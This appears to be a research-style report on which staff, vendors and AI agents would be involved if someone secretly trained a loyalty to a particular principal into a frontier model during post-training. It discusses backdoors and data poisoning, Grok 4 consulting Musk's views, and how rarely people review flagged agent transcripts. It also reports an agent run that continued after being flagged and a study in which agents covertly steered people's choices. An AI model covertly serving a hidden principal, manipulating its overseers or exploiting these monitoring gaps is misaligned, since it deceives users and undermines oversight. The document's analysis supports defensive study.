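# Who would have to be involved in giving a frontier AI model a hidden loyalty during post-training

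## What is a hidden loyalty, and what happens in post-training?

A hidden loyalty is a disposition to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests, which someone has deliberately trained into an AI model and kept secret. Researchers also call it a secret loyalty, and they call the person or organisation the model serves its principal. The concern is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because many institutions rely on the same few. If one of these models had a hidden loyalty, a ministry that used it to draft briefings or a bank that used it to write code would be relying on work that secretly favoured the principal.

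Developers train frontier AI models in two broad phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training is all the training that follows, which turns the text predictor into the assistant or agent that people use. Many employees and contractors handle the model during post-training, and the question is which of them would have to take part in giving it a hidden loyalty, which would have to know about it, and which could stop it. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a company's leadership ordered a hidden loyalty in a frontier model. The evidence comes from experiments on test models, real incidents of other kinds, and expert judgement, which deserve different amounts of trust.

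### The definition and its edges

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, defines a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, summarises the definition as also requiring that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. Under this definition, the principal need not have done the training or even asked for it.

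The paper sorts such loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how wide a range of situations triggers the loyalty. Action-space breadth is how freely the model can choose how to act on it. A loyalty that is narrow in both dimensions lies dormant until, for example, a particular password appears in the input, and then produces one predetermined action, such as a specific flaw in a piece of code. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models with a loyalty towards the narrow end. They trained versions of an open model at three sizes to favour a politician under specific conditions, and auditors who could examine only inputs and outputs mostly failed to detect the loyalty.

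At the opposite extreme, a model pursues its hidden goal all the time, with no password, and uses its full understanding of its situation to do so. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists this among the three attacks its author is most concerned about. The sample goal there is to advance one person's interests and to spread the same loyalty to other powerful AIs. Whether anyone could build such a model with present methods is an open question. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency for it but might acquire both in the near future. Other combinations are also possible. A password could switch on a loyalty that then leaves every further decision to the model, and a shopping assistant could favour one firm in every conversation just by listing its products first.

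Open bias is one of several things that are easy to confuse with a hidden loyalty. In *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, an xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". People may object to the slant, but xAI advertises it and customers can go elsewhere. The same holds for whatever a developer writes into a public model specification, its written account of how the model should behave. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties like these, whereas a hidden loyalty is designed to escape all three. Banerjee and Aarne add that a steady political slant is fairly easy to find by repeatedly questioning the model on politics. A slant can be easy to find without being disclosed, so if someone covertly trained a model to flatter a ruling party, that would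 count as a hidden loyalty even if the first competent tester spotted it.

A simple backdoor is closer to a hidden loyalty. The attacker chooses in advance both the trigger and the output it produces. Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts this with an attacker who specifies only a goal, "advance X's interests", and leaves the model to work out what serves it in each situation. That model needs some representation of who X is and what X wants, which a simple backdoor doesn't require. Kwon expects this kind of loyalty to take considerably more training data than a backdoor, though he treats the amount as an open empirical question.

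Sources differ somewhat on what counts as a secret loyalty. The two-dimensional map includes a password tied to one fixed action if it serves a principal, while Banerjee and Aarne separate basic backdoors from sophisticated loyalties. The broader usage is better for working out who would be involved, because Banerjee and Aarne observe that the method of planting the two may be technically identical and that they differ mainly in how capable the model is. Experiments on crude backdoors can therefore help identify whose work a loyalty would pass through, even where they provide little evidence of what a sophisticated loyal model would do.

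The last related concept is accidental misalignment, in which training produces goals that nobody wanted. Such goals usually have no principal, but a model could also drift into favouring its maker, since models tend to know who made them. The people who trained it would then have contributed to the loyalty without intending it. A deliberate loyalty requires someone who deliberately altered the data, the rewards or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour), and that person may have left a record of doing so.

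### Grok 4, the borderline case

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4. Within days users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some contested questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked whom the model supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and requested a one-word answer. The visible reasoning showed that the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". But another user reported that, when asked the same question, the model searched for Grok's own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", he got a much longer reply with a table of arguments on each side.

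The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, was an obvious possible cause. Willison got the model to print it and found no mention of consulting Musk; it included an instruction to look for sources representing all parties. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so consulted Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this behavior.

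On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and had searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". Engineers added a line to the prompt telling the model to answer from independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI also said that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was coming.

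The Grok case meets the definition's requirement of an identifiable beneficiary. Whether the habit was hidden is less clear, since xAI had not announced it but anyone who opened the model's reasoning could read it. There is no evidence of intent, and the visible searches count in xAI's favour, because a company that wanted to conceal such a habit would probably not have left them on display. Still, the explanation rests on xAI's own word and an outsider's inference from the model's behaviour, and neither can rule out that something in training rewarded agreement with the owner. Kwon and colleagues cite Grok as a model that "systematically" consulted one person's views, which seems a little strong for behaviour that changed with the wording of the question. If xAI's account is right, nobody had to know about the habit. Favouritism in a model's answers is a reason to investigate but does not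 by itself show that anyone arranged it.

### From base model to released model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the effect of post-training by comparing how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pre-training, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

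Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Staff assemble prompts paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers one token at a time. Lambert says this step mostly teaches the model format and basic instruction-following.

Many qualities are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, though, and for these developers collect comparisons. People see two answers to one prompt and mark the better. From a large pile of such judgements the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer *y* a score *r(y)*. In the standard version, training fits the scores to the rule

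$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so equal scores mean a coin toss and a wide gap means a confident preference. Once the reward model exists, it can score far more answers than any group of people could read.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Lambert stresses that this works on whole responses and carries over to new domains far better than fine-tuning does. A well-known hazard is that the score only approximates what people want, so a model trained hard enough against it will learn to produce answers that score well even when those answers aren't what people want.

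Not every score comes from a human rater. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer or run the code against tests, which developers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In other cases, a language model grades answers against a written rubric. Whoever writes the rubric then has influence that used to be spread across many annotators.

Distillation may follow, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student takes on the teacher's behaviour. Throughout post-training, the training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, and staff evaluate them for skill and safety. The last step is promotion, which is the decision to make one checkpoint the model people use and the technical step that carries it out. Developers can continue post-training even after promotion.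 The Allen Institute raised the benchmark average of a small model called OLMoE from 35 to 48 by changing little besides its post-training.

### From three steps to many teachers

In 2022 most of this fitted into one short pipeline. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, on human demonstrations, built a reward model from human comparisons, and then trained InstructGPT against that reward model with reinforcement learning. Finbarr Timbers, who worked with Lambert at the Allen Institute, says in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that a single small team could have done it. The stages below come from *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026).

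| Model | Date | Post-training in order |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | March 2022 | Fine-tuning on human answers; reward model; reinforcement learning |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | Six rounds, each with a reward model that filters sampled answers, then fine-tuning, then direct training on preference pairs |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Brief fine-tuning; reinforcement learning on reasoning; fine-tuning on selected outputs; final reinforcement learning |
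| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Six specialists by reinforcement learning; distillation into one model; one mixed run of reinforcement learning |
| MiMo Flash V2 (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | Fine-tuning; about six specialist teachers; distillation into one student |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | Fine-tuning; distillation from more than ten teachers, in two rounds |

The last two rows use a method with the unlovely name of multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train a set of specialists, one for mathematics, another for code and so on, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Then they train a single general student. The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and at every token (a word or a fragment of one) training compares the probabilities the student gave to the possible next tokens with those the relevant teacher would have given. The quantity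 it reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_{t} \pi_{\text{student}}(t)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(t)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(t)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens *t* and each π is the probability that a model gives to *t*. The penalty is heavy where the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. The student that comes out of this is the final model.

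Lambert and Timbers give two technical reasons for the change and one organisational reason. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another, and distillation techniques had matured. Training specialist models also lets a company divide the work among many teams in parallel. On the podcast Lambert says that running a complicated recipe means "wrangling an org chart", and that his own institute's recipe is simple partly because the institute could not grow enough to run a more complicated one. In his book he puts the technical teams behind language models at tens to hundreds of people.

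Not every developer follows this pattern. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trains three specialists but combines them by fine-tuning on their written reasoning, then runs a last round of reinforcement learning. The GLM-5 recipe covers reasoning, agent work and general tasks in sequence. All of this comes from developers who publish their recipes. We can only make informed guesses about how similar the training is for closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

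Splitting up the work probably means that more people contribute to the finished model but fewer of them see all of it. A team that trains the coding teacher has little reason to look at the mathematics teacher's training data. The people who run the merge work with each teacher's outputs and may know little about how the teacher came to produce them. With a larger staff, more people look at the model, but more people also rely on components they haven't checked themselves.

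### Four ways of being involved

Dozens of people work along this path, but that does not mean dozens would have to be in on a hidden loyalty. Acting, knowing, approving and only being in a position to notice are different kinds of involvement.

A knowing participant helps create the loyalty and is aware of it, like an engineer who adds a file of training examples because of whom the file will favour. An unwitting contributor does ordinary work that the loyalty depends on without knowing about it, like a colleague who launches a scheduled training run that includes the file. A gatekeeper is someone whose approval the model needs before it can go further, such as the manager who signs off a checkpoint for release. A detector is someone who could notice the change while doing their normal job, such as an analyst who reads transcripts to find out why answers have grown longer and notices odd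 praise for one company.

Only the participants who know about the loyalty have to keep it secret. Gatekeepers can approve a compromised model in good faith if the test results look fine, and detectors will miss the loyalty if they are busy with other work. One person can fill several of these roles, which matters most when the person who wants the loyalty is also the gatekeeper.

An incident at xAI in February 2025 illustrates the roles, though it involved a system prompt rather than training. For a time, Grok refused to use sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the system prompt, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". So one person made the change, and no gatekeeper stopped it. The detectors were X users, who read the new instruction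 in the prompt, which xAI makes public. Changes made in post-training are spread through the model's weights, so outsiders can't read them as text. Anyone trying to detect them must examine the training records, the model's behaviour or its internal activity.

The people who can approve a change to a model are often not the people who can make it. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, while junior researchers and engineers have direct access to the data, the training pipeline and the weights. An executive who wanted a loyal model might therefore need other people to do the work, without needing them to understand its purpose. An engineer working alone could do the work, but would then have to get it past the people who approve changes and anyone else who might notice.

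## Who works on a frontier model between pre-training and release?

An executive who wants a loyal model and an engineer who could make one both work among many other people, who fill roughly nine roles. One person may fill several roles at a small developer, while a single role may be a whole department at a large one. Two terms need defining. Red teams attack a model to find out how it fails. A practice environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a broken program, in which a model acts and receives a score.

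The table follows the usual order of work. Frontier developers don't publish their staff's permissions, so the access column is inferred from what each job requires. A given company may allow its staff more or less access than the table shows.

| Role | What it produces | What it probably can read or change | Who gets the work next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data suppliers | Example answers, comparisons of answers, practice environments | Their instructions and their own submissions | In-house data staff |
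| In-house data staff | The collected and filtered training data, including examples that other models wrote | Individual examples and whole sources, which they can edit, drop or add | Reward teams and owners of the final run |
| Authors of the model specification | The specification and its revisions | The text itself; they affect the weights only through colleagues who turn the text into data and scores | Data staff and reward teams |
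| Reward and reinforcement-learning teams | Reward models, grading rules, specialist models | Scoring rules, training code, checkpoints from their own runs | Owners of the final run |
| Owners of the final training run | Candidate checkpoints | The final mix of data and rewards, the order of the stages, the settings | Evaluators |
| Evaluators and red teams | Scores, transcripts, reports of failures | The behaviour of candidate checkpoints, and sometimes their internal activity; they have no need to change weights | Owners of the final run and executives |
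| Executives who approve release | The decision to release, delay or retrain | Summaries of test results; they can order changes that other people make | Release engineers |
| Release engineers | The running service | Which checkpoint the service loads, and the system prompt | Users |
| Infrastructure and security staff | Computing clusters, storage, accounts, logs | Possibly every file above, as administrators | All the other roles |

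Even a small fix can involve several teams. Suppose users complain that a model invents court cases. The specification team decides and writes down what the model should do when it can't find a precedent. Data staff order examples based on that passage, and a supplier finds lawyers to write them. The reward team builds a grader that looks up each case the model cites and gives a low score if the case doesn't exist. The owners of the final run try the new examples and grader on a small model, check that its other skills haven't suffered, and then include both in the full-size run. Evaluators measure how often the new checkpoint still invents cases. An executive reads their summary and agrees to the release, and a release engineer switches the service to the new checkpoint.

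In this story, the lawyers never see the grader, and the executive probably never reads a training example. Many jobs let someone change a model or see how it behaves, but not both. A data engineer can alter what a model learns without ever talking to the trained model. An evaluator may know the model's behaviour better than anyone else at the company but be unable to change its weights. The owners of the final run are unusual because they can do a good deal of both.

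Administrators are a special case. They contribute nothing to the content of the model, so a map of the training recipe would leave them out. But someone has to run the storage system that holds the training data and the checkpoints, and that person may be able to reach files that their colleagues can't. (What they could do to a finished model's weights depends on controls that come up later.)

Evaluators may not test exactly the model that is released. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, researchers often run evaluations on "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public version. These researchers therefore have access to models that the public won't use, and what they find in one variant may not hold for another.

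### How developers organise the training teams

Nathan Lambert calls the structure of these teams at the leading companies "a closely guarded secret" in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, the fullest public account of it. He draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier companies. He wrote the article as advice on how to run such a team well, so it describes good practice, and some companies surely fall short of that.

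He mainly observes that the core language-modelling team stays small, ideally with everyone in one room, while the company around it grows. Companies can expand the groups that gather data, write evaluations or connect the parts, because those groups don't have to design things jointly. At developers large enough to divide post-training among teams, the reasoning team is often separate from the others. One team may work on training algorithms while others handle the model's character or the variants that business customers use. So the people who decide what personality a model should have may be on a different team from the people who write the code that trains it.

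The central group stays small because someone has to combine everyone's work. Many teams compete to get their improvements into one model, and Lambert thinks adding more people to make the final choices wouldn't help. He is firmest about this for pre-training, where there are only a few large runs a year. Post-training staff also have to integrate improvements at certain points, but the improvements can arrive more or less continuously. Late changes to the recipe are therefore probably routine, and a colleague who saw new data added a month before release would have no particular reason to be surprised.

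Lambert also tells companies to avoid information silos, so that people can build quickly on one another's successes. This openness could make a hidden loyalty harder to keep secret, because more people can read the data and results and might notice something odd. If the company is careless, more people can probably edit the data too, but a storage system can let fifty people read a file and only two change it. Frontier developers don't disclose whether they set permissions this way.

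In his account, leaders mainly cause trouble, for example by telling a team to follow a technical decision that experiments don't support. On a healthy team, he says, information flows upwards from the people training the models. An unexplained order to include a certain dataset ought to look strange there, and could cause an argument, because everyone expects results to justify a change. The same order could pass without comment at a company where the team is used to such orders.

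The best-documented training project, Tülu 3, is smaller than anything at the frontier. It was the Allen Institute's post-training of Llama 3.1, which ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024, and its paper has more than twenty authors. According to Interconnects, the team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, most of them from its own experiments. Around 80% of the experiments used the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, and about 19% used the 70-billion-weight model. Only a handful used the 405-billion-weight model, and each of those ran on 256 processors for several days.

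A team of twenty with a thousand checkpoints mostly knows its models through tables of scores. Tülu 3 had about ten main evaluations, and Lambert says frontier laboratories aim for hundreds. A score for mathematics or for following instructions helps the team decide which experiment worked, but nobody would expect it to show whom the model favours. But full-size runs are rare and expensive, and few people start them. An investigator who wanted to know what went into the released model would have only a few runs to check, if the company had kept the records.

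Few people fully understand even their own company's post-training recipe. Lambert, a specialist who has led post-training projects, says on the Interconnects podcast that organisations often want his advice, but that he doesn't know how to give it without "spending twenty hours a week" on the details. An executive who has only an afternoon for a release decision will have to rely on the training team's account of its own work.

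### How many people is that?

Total headcount is the easiest number to find and probably the least useful. Anthropic has disclosed the most because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its registration statement lists about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four in five of the employees on the later date had therefore joined after the end of 2024.

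Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes a separate company report in which technical employees make up 56% of the workforce. That share of 5,300 people is roughly 3,000. This is a very loose upper limit on the number who handle a model in post-training, since a company like Anthropic also needs technical employees to build its apps and keep its network running, and most of them have no obvious reason to work on a training run.

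Job advertisements are more informative about what kinds of team exist. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the openings at several leading developers in early March 2026 for the research organisation Epoch AI. Research made up 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Anthropic would have about 600 researchers if the same 12% held for its existing staff, but that estimate is unreliable because, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, twenty openings could belong to a large team that is growing or to a team that doesn't exist yet, and one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none.

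Anthropic was hiring for an Environment Scaling team that builds practice environments and manages the outside companies that supply them, so one team makes, orders and receives this material. Another Anthropic team, Universes, builds long, realistic tasks for training agents. OpenAI advertised for a Synthetic RL team, whose methods include simulators, synthetic feedback and having models play against themselves. With these methods, much of the feedback that shapes a model would come from software rather than annotators.

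xAI stood out with 27 open roles in human data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no openings specifically for human labellers, which Denain and Hutcheson attribute to outsourcing or to less visible hiring. The person who compares two answers may be an employee with a company account at one developer and a contractor several firms removed at another, and their access could differ accordingly.

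Based on these figures and Lambert's range of tens to hundreds for the technical teams, a reasonable guess is that a few hundred employees at a large developer handle the data, rewards, runs or tests for a given model. Perhaps a few dozen have a real say in what goes into the final run. Both guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and neither includes the outside workers who write examples and compare answers.

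### Why a list of contributors doesn't settle it

Developers often credit contributors by name in their technical reports, but the number of names can be much larger than the number of people who would have had to be involved. More than twenty people are credited on Tülu 3, though Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach. The others helped to discover what works, and once a method is public, a much smaller group can repeat it.

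A model's list of contributors records credit, so it isn't a very good guide to who could edit the relevant files in the week someone added a hidden loyalty. A researcher may invent a technique that every later model uses but never have permission to start a full-size run. An administrator who can overwrite any checkpoint may not be listed, because they wrote no part of the recipe. The list also includes everyone who helped over many months, even people who left before the final run began.

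It is even harder to tell from a contributor list what each person knew. Someone listed under evaluation may have spent the whole project on mathematics problems and not know what data the character team was training on. Credit can also reflect office politics. Lambert warns companies against forcing individual colleagues' work into the final product in search of "a contribution", which suggests this happens. An investigator would learn more from the data store's access logs than from the acknowledgements.

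### The AI agents that do part of the work

All these counts leave out AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. The table has no separate row for them because they contribute to the work listed in most rows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems but doesn't yet have a system that designs its own successor unaided.

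The most detailed account is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It compiles developers' disclosures up to November 2026 and concludes that agents now write most research code, generate and filter training data, and supply the scores in post-training runs. They also build the environments in which developers test models, and summarise the findings. These tasks make up much of the work of data staff, reward teams and evaluators.

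The report mixes figures that the companies published with conclusions that its authors drew from them, so the table below keeps the two apart.

| Subject | The company's own figure | What Pistillo and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Code at Anthropic | Claude wrote over 90% of the code merged into the codebase | Developers are close to handing over the execution of research work entirely |
| Research at Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | Agents may soon choose research directions and authorise major decisions |
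| Review at Anthropic | Monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week; people read about 50 | People review roughly 0.0001% of agent activity, or less |
| Work at OpenAI | 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour in research | Counts of this kind will soon say little about how far the handover has gone |
| Review at OpenAI | Reports on how it monitors its internal coding agents | Between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding sessions reach a human reviewer |

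The first row is weaker evidence about who controls the code than it seems, because an engineer who requests a change and approves the result has made the decision even if they didn't write the code. But Pistillo and colleagues quote an admission by Anthropic that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". An employee who does that can unwittingly help give a model a hidden loyalty.

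The 26% covers work that the AI "leads", which Anthropic defines as completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise it, correct its course and approve the output. Anthropic says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the research the company measured. It also says that the AI at least "collaborates", meaning that it does large pieces under close human direction, in more than 90% of the work.

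Hours are a cruder measure, because an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's. Financial Express reports that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees direct were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and nineteen times as many in the research organisation. But Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though no reviewer reads 45 times faster.

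That leaves the question of who checks the agents' work. Anthropic uses AI monitors to read transcripts of agent sessions and flag those that look harmful. It says they flag one or two in every thousand, and that this comes to about 100,000 flags a week. Software then filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50 of the transcripts. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues worked backwards:

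$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50\text{ million} \qquad \frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100\text{ million}$$

Fifty transcripts out of 50 to 100 million a week is between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. The report's headline claim, that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, is more conservative and also covers OpenAI.

The arithmetic is right if the inputs are, but the headline is broader than the evidence. The 50 transcripts are only those that reach a dedicated safety review. Engineers also watch their own agents and reject bad work, but nobody has published how much of this they do. The 50 are not a random sample either, because they have passed through several filters meant to pick out the worst cases. The figures also cover only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Apollo has a stake in the subject, because it has tested the monitors of both Anthropic and OpenAI and its report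 argues for a new transparency standard.

Even so, the filters have to work, and the evidence on the last stage is poor. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human-review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. In at least one case, a monitor at OpenAI flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

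Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about agents that pursue their own goals, but a person could also use agents to help plant a loyalty. An engineer who once needed a colleague to clean a dataset or run a batch of tests can now ask an agent, so there is one less person who might question the work's purpose. The agent's session does leave a transcript, which a monitor may read. It isn't publicly known whether these monitors would flag a strange request from an authorised employee, as opposed to strange conduct by the agent. That seems to me the more important gap in the disclosures, since by the company's own figures a human is very unlikely to come across the session by chance.

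### Who makes the final decision?

People still make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have handed over decision-making less than any other part of the work, and that these decisions remain with chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and the officers in charge of safety policy. The body of their report doesn't support the suggestion in its summary that the rise to 26% means companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. That figure concerns agents leading research tasks under supervision, which is very different from authorising a release.

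Pistillo and colleagues have a better argument for concern, that a person can have formal authority over a decision and still follow the AI agent that prepared it. They cite a trial in which Anthropic researchers had each participant work with an AI agent secretly assigned to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, an executive who reads an AI-written summary of AI-run tests is in a similar position to those participants.

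Several executives at Anthropic share responsibility for a model. In November 2025, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Jared Kaplan oversaw the development of the underlying models alongside other technical leaders, and Jan Leike led alignment science. Rahul Patil ran the engineering organisation as chief technology officer, and Vitaly Gudanets was chief information security officer. On paper, different people are responsible for making the model, studying its behaviour and protecting it. This division would make it harder for any one of them to arrange a loyalty unnoticed if the others can refuse to take part, which we can't tell from their job titles.

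Mint reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that any four of them can decide an ordinary issue. Those votes give the founders legal control over the company, and so over who manages it, but not access to the training cluster. A founder who also runs a department may have that access.

### What outsiders cannot see

Public documents rarely cover any of this. The reports that accompany new models describe the model and its test results but, as Pistillo and colleagues observe, not how the company organises its research or how much of it AI agents do. When companies do disclose these things, they do so voluntarily and use their own measures, which makes comparison difficult. Anthropic has said it is considering a rule that people must approve "certain decisions" in AI research, but it hasn't specified which ones.

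Independent assessors see more, but not necessarily enough to inform anyone else. The research organisation METR published an assessment of research automation at Anthropic in November 2026. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive of its kind so far, but say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted. The assessors also planned to verify how much computing power went to safety work, but that check was dropped midway through the project.

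California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months, but the reports are not public. According to Transformer, an earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed this and now file them with a state office, where a single adviser reviews them. The law sets no minimum standard for their content. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said of the result, "There's no way to know from the outside."

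The most important missing information is who holds which permissions. Outsiders don't know how many people at any frontier developer can edit the final data mix, or whether one of them can do it without a second person's approval. They also don't know who can start a full-size training run, whether the administrators who keep the logs can alter them, or whether an agent inherits all the access of the employee who launches it. Two companies with identical organisation charts could differ on all of these points, and the number of people needed to plant a loyalty would then differ too.

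## Would data vendors and annotators have to take part?

Giving a model a hidden loyalty almost certainly doesn't require the cooperation of data vendors or annotators. If it did, thousands of people outside the developer might have to keep the secret, because outside suppliers probably employ most of the people who contribute to a model's post-training data. It is harder to rule out that a supplier could do some damage without help from inside the developer.

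*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest and oldest public descriptions of annotators' work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote example answers and also ranked the model's answers, between four and nine at a time, so a single prompt could yield up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

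OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune InstructGPT and 33,000 to train its reward model. Another 31,000 needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. OpenAI has disclosed much less since then. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers shape their models' values, found no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 or later work.

### From the order to the training run

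*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes how a developer buys comparisons from a vendor. The developer and vendor sign a contract and agree on long instructions full of corner cases and priorities. Annotators then compare answers from a recent version of the developer's own model, because comparisons of another model's answers are less useful for training.

The data arrives in weekly batches. In Lambert's example, a small contract worth about $500,000, deliveries last six weeks. The developer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality, and hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never gets into a final model.

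*WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that searched the web for answers, describes some quality checks. Prospective contractors did a paid trial lasting a few hours, and researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparison tasks themselves, gave the same tasks to every contractor, and monitored how often people agreed. Such checks are good at finding careless workers but would be worse at finding one with a hidden purpose, because honest annotators often disagree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

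In-house staff then filter the data they have bought and decide how much of it to use. According to Interconnects, Apple's team did this for its 2024 models by varying the share of each source in the fine-tuning data, training a model on each mixture, comparing the results on benchmarks and removing the sources that helped least. A supplier in that position can't know how much of the final mix its work will make up, or whether it will be used at all.

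### Who sells the data, and for how much

Nobody has good statistics on the whole market. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the industry, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI developers spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, and that about five companies accounted for the vast majority of it.

Mercor, one of the largest data vendors, recruits specialists such as lawyers, doctors and programmers to write and grade training material. Its chief executive said it was billing $2 billion a year, twice the rate of four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of billings. According to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026), Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion.

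Its rival Surge AI has more than a million workers and has contracts with most leading developers, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. One supplier can therefore contribute to several competing models at once, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

A newer part of the trade is selling environments in which models practise tasks. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies that sell them. Some build copies of shopping or delivery websites so that a model can learn to navigate them. Others imitate office software or set programming tasks. Software engineers build the environment, and specialists from the relevant profession often design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what counts as success. The developer therefore buys both the tasks and a way of scoring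 the model on them.

Most environment companies have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic uses more than a dozen of them, while OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Researchers on different teams at Google DeepMind arrange their own purchases. The two trades are also merging. Futurum Group's *Mercor's Acquisition of Deeptune* (2026) reports Mercor's July announcement that it was buying Deeptune, an environment maker.

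These purchases vary greatly in size:

| Purchase | Approximate price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One copied website | $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Hundreds of copied websites for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Several million dollars, at that price | Kourabi and Patel |
| A small six-week contract for comparisons | $500,000 | Lambert |
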